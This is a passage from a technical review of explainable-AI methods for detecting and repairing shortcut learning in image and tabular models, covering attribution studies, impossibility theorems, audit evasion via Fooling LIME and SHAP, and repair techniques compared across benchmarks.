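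| Training pictures | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows a typical shortcut, with the best score on familiar data and a large drop when the cue stops working. The networks in the second row did about equally well on all three test sets.

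Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They measured the average absolute attribution of the pixels in the watermark and divided it by the average for the whole picture. A score of 1 means that the two averages were equal. These are the average scores for cat pictures with the watermark, and the results for dogs were similar.

| Method | Trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | Trained with watermarks on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
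|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

(Deconvolution runs a network's signals backwards, Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients, and the αβ-rule weights positive and negative contributions separately.)

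The networks that had learned the shortcut scored only slightly higher than those trained with uninformative watermarks. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored highest. An edge filter, which does not use the model, scored 1.79. Across the study, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the score. Whether the training watermarks were informative or evenly distributed explained 2% to 3%.

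That last figure slightly understates how well the methods tell the models apart, because it includes test pictures without a watermark. With the αβ-rule, the gap between 2.11 and 1.77 is noticeable. But an auditor normally has one model and nothing to compare it with, and would see a bright watermark either way.

The high scores in the last column are partly justified. Adding watermarks lowered the AUC of those networks from 0.898 to as little as 0.847, so the watermark affected their output even though they had not learned it as a cue. The middle column is better evidence of a false alarm, but its scores use absolute values. Positive and negative attributions within the watermark could cancel, so a signed total for the whole watermark might have distinguished the models better.

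Clark and colleagues helped explain this effect by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest shade and 1 for the darkest, and training new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients mostly did the same. These methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline, which was zero in this study. A bright watermark has high values under the usual code and low ones under the reversed code, so its score changes even if the network treats it the same way.

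A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. To create a shortcut, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUC of 0.968, but only 0.643 when the changes no longer depended on the class. All the attribution methods except deconvolution gave more importance to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

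Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the copyright-tag shortcut found in the horse photographs. A heatmap that highlights the tag is weak evidence of a shortcut, since heatmaps might highlight it for any model. But in the horse case, only one of the two models' heatmaps highlighted the tag, and the editing tests confirmed the shortcut without heatmaps.

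The study used small convolutional networks and each method's default settings, so it does not establish how large the effect is with other networks or settings. The colour-code problem should hardly affect the HYPERVIEW forests, because a decision tree uses only the order of a feature's values. Reversing the scale would mirror the tree and leave the SHAP values unchanged.

### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

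In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. Each shortcut was a visual cue that always appeared with one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

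They then compared each model's heatmaps for tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
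| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in faulty models, but also in normal ones. For dog breeds, the heatmaps for the two kinds of model were nearly indistinguishable. This result agrees with the watermark study. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

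An auditor who does not know the cue may look only at pictures without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' heatmaps of untagged pictures and concluded that the methods could not reveal the fault. The similarity scores are hard to interpret. For bone age, three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so the heatmaps did differ. But separately trained models may differ for many reasons, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

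In a contest, some test pictures normally contain the cue too, so an auditor who studies enough of them will find it, as happened with the horse tag. The cue is harder to find when the organisers have cleaned the test pictures, or when it is as diffuse as a blur.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which group a network belonged to. On new networks that sorted simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time from heatmaps when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time even on pictures from the affected class that did not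 contain the cue.

This is a good reason to develop better tools, but it does not yet solve the auditor's problem. The researchers needed dozens of networks with a fault they had planted to train the classifier. An auditor who could do that for a real model would already know which cue to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The faulty model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

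Telling people about possible shortcuts helped with only one method, TCAV, where it lowered the median to 2. The user gives TCAV example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how strongly that concept affects the output. It can therefore confirm a shortcut the user already suspects but is unlikely to reveal a new one. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues advise testing pictures that contain the suspected cue and computing the attribution for the class that the cue favours.

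### What an attribution cannot determine

Suppose three models each use one feature, whose background values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an auditor wants to explain their predictions for a field with a value of 5. All three predict 20 for this field and 12.5 for any value below 4 or above 6. Between 4 and 6, one stays at 20, one rises from 15 to 25, and one falls from 25 to 15. Each model's average prediction is 14, so SHAP attributes the difference of 6 to the feature in all three. The auditor cannot tell from this number whether a slightly higher feature value would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

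Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Second, if a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

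The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the example, so it does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a tag is present. Some of the background data must lie outside the range that the auditor is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the example and almost any way further off. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

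Under these assumptions, no rule that judges the model's behaviour near the example from the feature's attribution alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, such a rule's rate of correct alarms is no higher than its rate of false alarms. The proof builds pairs of models like those above, which behave differently near the example but have the same attribution for the feature.

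Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, where attributions might be more reliable than on these constructed pairs. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On some tables, simpler methods did much better, including the plain gradient and LIME, which makes random changes to one example and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. On images, every method was close to guessing.

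These results concern small changes near a single example. Removing a tag, however, is a large change, and an auditor who studies many examples has more evidence. In the one-feature case, a dependence plot would separate the three models, because the attribution at each value is the prediction minus 14. The plot would be less conclusive for a model with strong interactions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and watching the output. The number of trials needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose the output never moves by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to detect a movement of 0.01 when the input changes by up to 0.05. Five random trials then find a sensitive feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes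 about 20,000 trials to reach a detection rate of over 90%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so an auditor first needs a short list of suspect features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If two features are near-duplicates, two equally good models may differ in which one they mainly rely on. A ranking that puts the features in the same order for both models must be wrong about one model. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting such features as tied, which would have suited the overlapping features in the HYPERVIEW models.

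### When the model's owner wants to hide something

KernelSHAP and LIME explain a model by running it on altered examples, many of which don't resemble real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model's owner can exploit this to mislead an auditor.

Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants because of their race. The owner adds a second program that detects whether an application looks real. The system then uses race for real applications and something harmless, such as the size of the loan, for the unrealistic ones that an explanation method produces. The explanation correctly describes how the system treats the unrealistic applications, so race hardly appears in it, even though race decides every real case. Permutation importance and other tests that feed the model unrealistic inputs can be fooled in the same way. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes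 a defence against such attacks.

The best defence depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who can only send queries should use real records and compare pairs that are alike in everything relevant except the suspect feature, because the hidden program would treat both records as genuine. The owner should not know which queries belong to the audit.

An auditor who has the code and internal weights can look for a separate detector, although one built into a large network would be hard to recognise. If the auditor also has the training data, they can train a new model and compare its behaviour with the original's. These checks don't help if the owner submits one model for audit and uses another, so the auditor also needs a sample of real decisions to compare with the audited model's answers.

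### How people read explanations

A correct explanation still fails if the reader does not recognise the problem it reveals. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. For each decision, participants saw five other pictures that supposedly affected the AI in a similar way. If all five shared the original's background, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

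The researchers varied four things independently, and the participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave higher ratings when the AI seemed to keep track of the three relevant features. They should have given lower ratings when it kept the background the same, but on average they did not. Forty had no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred varied ones. When the distance varied, the AI seemed to be ignoring the most important feature, and a constant background then suggested a shortcut. Yet participants rated the AI higher in that case than when the background also varied. An instruction video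 had warned them that overly similar pictures might make the AI less robust.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered the easier question of whether the pictures showed what matters for danger. Participants may also have found it easier to compare pictures with a constant background. They were not AI or railway experts, and they saw example pictures instead of attribution scores, so professional auditors reading a SHAP chart might do better. But the repeated background was unusually obvious. In a real dataset, the common element might be sunny weather or a rural setting, which is much harder to notice.

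Asking people to rate an AI's performance may be part of the problem. An auditor could instead ask them to predict how well the model would perform at a different railway station, which would draw their attention to the background.

### The case for using attributions anyway

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that critics often judge explanations against the wrong purpose. (Samek co-developed LRP.) They distinguish explanations that help users trust a decision from those that help experts question a model, find its faults and fix them. In their view, no single method gives the true explanation, so an expert should combine several, compare different models that perform equally well, and treat the work as exploration. They also say explanations can generate hypotheses for scientific research, and an auditor can use them the same way.

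This handles the false alarms well. If a heatmap highlights a harmless watermark, the auditor can edit it out and find that the model does just as well. If SHAP highlights a light meter, the auditor can check whether its reading predicts the soil. The theorem about small changes also matters less if the auditor uses attributions only to choose which features to query. The auditor still spends time on false leads, and that time could be considerable if every conspicuous object produces one.

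Their advice to compare models would help especially with conspicuous cues. A watermark is equally bright for every model, so a difference between two models' heatmaps is more informative than either heatmap alone. Combining several methods offers less protection. All five methods in the watermark study highlighted the harmless watermark, so their agreement would have made the false alarm more convincing.

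The argument does not cover faults that attributions miss. An auditor has no reason to test for a blurred background if no heatmap reveals it, or for a feature that the model's owner has hidden. Even a visible clue doesn't help if the reader thinks a constant background is a good sign. To find these faults, an auditor needs other grounds for suspicion, such as how the data was collected, where the model fails or how it performs at a new site.

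## Can removing inputs repair a model that uses a shortcut?

An auditor who has confirmed a shortcut can repair the model by deleting the inputs that carry it and retraining, provided the remaining inputs don't carry the same information. This can conflict with pruning, which keeps the features the model relies on most and so often keeps a shortcut that repair would delete.

Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a disease from two clinical measurements and whether their scan has a hospital tag. Half of the people are ill. Each measurement averages 1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people, with independent, normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1). In the original hospital, the tag is on 95% of ill people's scans and 5% of healthy people's. In a new hospital, it is on half of scans, whether or not the person is ill. The table gives the share of wrong diagnoses for the best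 model that can be learned from the original hospital's data.

| Inputs kept | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4% | 18.1% |
| Tag and one measurement | 4.0% | 34.4% |
| Tag only | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Both measurements, no tag | 7.9% | 7.9% |

SHAP would rank the tag first. If the model outputs the log-odds of disease, the tag's global importance is 2.9, compared with 2.3 for each measurement. An auditor who follows this ranking to get a smaller model will drop one measurement and then the other. Each step appears to lose little accuracy on the original hospital's test data, but the final model does no better than chance at the new hospital. Deleting the tag looks like the worst choice on the original data because it triples the errors there, but it produces the best model for the new hospital.

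The repair helps only if the tag becomes much less reliable in the new hospital. If the tag still matched the diagnosis more than about 79% of the time there, the model with all three inputs would make fewer errors than the repaired one.

### When deletion fails

Deletion works in this example because the tag is a separate input and the measurements cannot replace it. Suppose every scan with a tag also has a slightly darker border. A model retrained without the tag can learn the border instead, and its errors will stay at 2.4% and 18.1%. If deleting a top-ranked input barely changes the error, the auditor should suspect a duplicate. To check, the auditor can train a model to predict the tag from the other inputs, using ill people only. If it succeeds, those inputs carry information about the tag that does not come from the disease.

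In images, a cue may have no specific location. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) deals with vision networks whose internal values contain traces of the camera that took the picture. These traces are probably spread over many pixels, so cropping can't remove them.

Deleting one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) analyse linear models with more features than training examples. Many such models fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only training example has a target of 2, and one genuine feature and two shortcuts all equal 1. The model gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing the first shortcut raises the other two weights to 1. Khani and Liang found a similar effect in photographs of celebrities, where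 removing hair colour made a model less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

Deletion can even increase the error on new data. In another of their examples, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, but z₂ is 0 in the training data, so the model cannot learn its effect. If a cue equals z₁ + z₂, a model that uses it predicts 2z₁ + z₂, which includes half of the missing effect, while a model without it predicts only 2z₁. If the cue were z₁ − z₂, using it would shift predictions in the wrong direction, and deleting it would help. An auditor cannot tell which case applies from the training data alone, because z₂ never varies there.

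### Removing the cue from the training data

When a cue covers part of an image, blanking out its pixels also destroys whatever lies underneath. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the cue, using a dictionary of small patterns, such as pen strokes, that add up to an image.

1. Learn a dictionary from the contaminated training images.
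2. Express each image as a weighted sum of a few patterns plus a remainder, so that the total is exactly the original image.
3. Use an attribution method such as LRP to score the patterns instead of the pixels.
4. Mark the cue's position with a mask, and rank the patterns by how much of their attribution falls inside it.
5. Subtract the highest-ranked patterns from every training image, and train again.

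Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after adding a watermark to every 6 in the training set. They used a dictionary of 400 patterns and measured accuracy on test images where the watermark was equally likely to appear on any digit. The table shows how much they had to remove to reach the best accuracy, and how far that accuracy fell below that of a model trained without watermarks.

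| Watermark | Patterns removed | Pixels removed, using LRP | Shortfall with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line in varying places | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Small signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

Removing about 4 to 23 patterns was enough. The cleaned digits looked almost natural, while blanking pixels left grey areas with sharp edges. Methods based on Fourier or wavelet patterns distorted the whole digit.

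These results come from favourable conditions. The mask told the method exactly where the watermark was, and the removal budgets in the table are the ones that gave the highest test accuracy. An auditor would have to find the cue first and choose a budget without knowing the test accuracy. For the last step, the main text describes training new models from scratch, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the old ones. Schnake and colleagues argue that clean data will protect every model trained on it later, and only training from scratch would test that claim.

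### Suppressing the cue inside the network

An auditor can also leave the images unchanged and modify the network's internal values, as Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) does.

1. Collect images of one class, some with the cue and some without.
2. Record the network's internal values for each image at a chosen layer.
3. Find the direction v in which these values change when the cue is present.
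4. Insert a step after that layer that sets every image's position along v to the average for images without the cue.
5. If necessary, fine-tune the later layers while keeping the earlier ones fixed.

If a is the list of internal values, z is the average for cue-free images and v has length 1, the inserted step is

new a = a − [v · (a − z)] v

For example, let a = (3, 5), z = (2, 1) and v = (0, 1). The new values are (3, 1), so the first number is unchanged and the second no longer indicates the cue.

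A related method, RR-ClArC (for "Right Reason"), fine-tunes the network with a penalty added to the training objective. The penalty is proportional to the square of the output's slope along v, so it trains the network's output not to change with movement in that direction.

Both methods need the cue's direction to be separate from the directions that carry useful information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tested a similar technique on a language model by repeatedly erasing whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a cue. Erasing information about punctuation barely affected the model's accuracy, but erasing how many words two sentences shared reduced it significantly, because the model needed that information in combination with other features. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) tested a variant called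 A-ClArC, which adds the cue to every image's internal values instead of removing it. This reduced reliance on a planted cue but lowered accuracy with and without the cue.

Developers can instead try to separate the shortcut cue from the diagnostic information during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, divided a network's internal values into one part that predicts the diagnosis and another that predicts the cue (such as the patient's sex), with a penalty to discourage statistical dependence between them. The best models combined this with rebalancing, which shows the network rare combinations of cue and diagnosis more often. These models did better than those trained with rebalancing alone and took about as long to train.

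### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a network has learned the genuine features but gives them too little weight. The developer assembles a small dataset in which the cue is equally common in every class, then retrains only the last layer on it.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, applied this approach to skin cancer. In their training data, nearly half of the benign images contained a coloured calibration patch, but none of the malignant ones did. For the test, they also pasted patches into malignant images.

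| Test images | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 3,158 | 92% | 81% |
| Benign, with patch | 2,763 | 99% | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 821 | 57% | 75% |
| Malignant, patch added | 821 | 37% | 51% |

The network found more cancers but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy stayed at 84%. It still missed about half of the cancers beside a patch. Some of its neurons responded mainly to the patch and some mainly to the lesion, while others switched between the two from image to image. When Le and colleagues disconnected the neurons most specific to the patch before retraining, accuracy on cancers beside a patch rose only to 56%. Neither reweighting nor removing whole neurons can fully separate two signals that share a neuron.

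### Training on counterexamples

The balanced data that DFR needs may not exist. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) create the missing examples with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

1. Take a training image and use an image generator to change it just enough to reverse the model's answer.
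2. Ask a teacher, who may be a human expert, whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the model on the larger set, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a model has learned to predict blond hair from a person's sex. To reverse the model's prediction for a blond woman, the generator might give her a man's face and leave her hair blond. The teacher still labels the image as blond, so the model gains an example that contradicts the shortcut. The teacher does not need to know the shortcut in advance. The method works even when the original data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, whereas DFR needs some.

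The teacher and the generator both have to be good. With a teacher that answered at random, the model's accuracy dropped to chance. On images of tissue samples, the chosen generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but three alternative generators did not improve it.

### A comparison of five methods

Delzer and Bender compared DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups it finds hardest. They used five image tasks:

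- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is a celebrity smiling? The cue is the opacity of a watermark.
- Blond: does a celebrity have blond hair? The cue is the person's sex.
- Camelyon17: does a tissue sample contain cancer? The cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: has an ovarian follicle started to grow? The cue is its size.

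The first four tasks each had two versions, and each version had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the answer in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class, while 98% of the images in the other class had the same cue value. Each group of exceptions therefore had 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its natural mix of 1,507 images, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

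All five methods started from the same faulty networks. Accuracy is the equally weighted average over the four combinations of class and cue. The table gives accuracy before repair, in per cent, and the percentage points each method added. All the methods except CFKD received the correct cue label for every image.

| Task | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
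| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
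| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions, but it did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Its accuracy on the worst group was still about 52% or lower in four of the nine versions, roughly what guessing would give.

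CFKD had an advantage in this comparison because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data. CFKD therefore benefited indirectly from data that the other methods never saw. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set. On most tasks, the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so it had almost nothing left to learn from them. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images.

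The study is also not independent evidence for CFKD. Both researchers helped write the 2025 paper, and five of the nine CFKD scores are identical in the two papers. But DFR's score on Follicles rose from 73.3 in the first paper to 82.7 in the second, so the size of CFKD's lead depends partly on how the researchers set up the methods they compared it with.

In practice, an auditor rarely has correct cue labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy, but got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on Follicles fell to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network.

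Choosing the settings was just as difficult, because two validation images are weak evidence of how a model performs on a whole group. Even on Follicles, which had more, the researchers used the validation data to choose a P-ClArC model with 76.6% accuracy when a nearly identical one would have reached 81.1%. The problem is worst for methods with many settings, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one model gets the few exceptions right by luck.

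### The cost on the original benchmark

A successful repair often lowers the model's score on the original test set, because the shortcut helped there. In the hospital example, the model with all three inputs misdiagnoses 0.7% of people when the tag is right and 35% when it is wrong. Without the tag, it misdiagnoses 7.9% in both cases. Most people in the original test set have the right tag, so removing this input raises the overall error on that set.

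Le and colleagues found the same pattern with birds. They trained each network on the same number of pictures but varied the share that showed a bird against an unusual background, such as a waterbird over land. When that share rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 46% to 84%, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 91% to 83%. On a benchmark with 95% of its waterbirds over water, the sounder network, trained with the 50% share, would therefore score 83% on waterbirds, while the network trained with the 5% share would score 89%.

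The evidence on what each method costs is uneven.

| Method | Effect on data like the original benchmark |
|---|---|
| Deleting the input | Error rises from 2.4% to 7.9% in the hospital example |
| Subtracting dictionary patterns | Schnake and colleagues report accuracy only on data where the cue is uninformative |
| Suppressing a direction | No visible loss on the common groups in Squares, but A-ClArC lowered accuracy with and without a planted cue |
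| Retraining the last layer | Accuracy falls from about 91% to 88% on the skin images |
| Training on counterexamples | Delzer and Bender report only accuracy by group, not on the original mix |

The figures for the skin images exclude malignant images with pasted patches because the original data had none. After the repair, the network missed 25% of cancers, down from 43%, but its 88% accuracy on this mix was no better than that of a program that always answered "benign". A clinic would have to decide whether finding those additional cancers justifies the extra false alarms.

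A lower benchmark score can also mean that the repair damaged the model. To tell the difference, an auditor needs test data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. If accuracy rises on that data, the shortcut had been raising the benchmark score. If accuracy falls too, the repair probably removed something the model needed.

The HYPERVIEW winner would be difficult to repair even if someone confirmed that it recognises farms. Differences between farms could affect every band, so deleting a few features would probably leave the shortcut in place. Suppressing a direction and retraining the last layer both require a neural network, and the audited models are forests. The organisers could instead reweight the training fields so that all three farms have similar soil values, if the farms' ranges overlap. The repaired model might well score worse than the original on the contest's test fields,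 and the organisers would need fields from a fourth farm to tell whether it was better.
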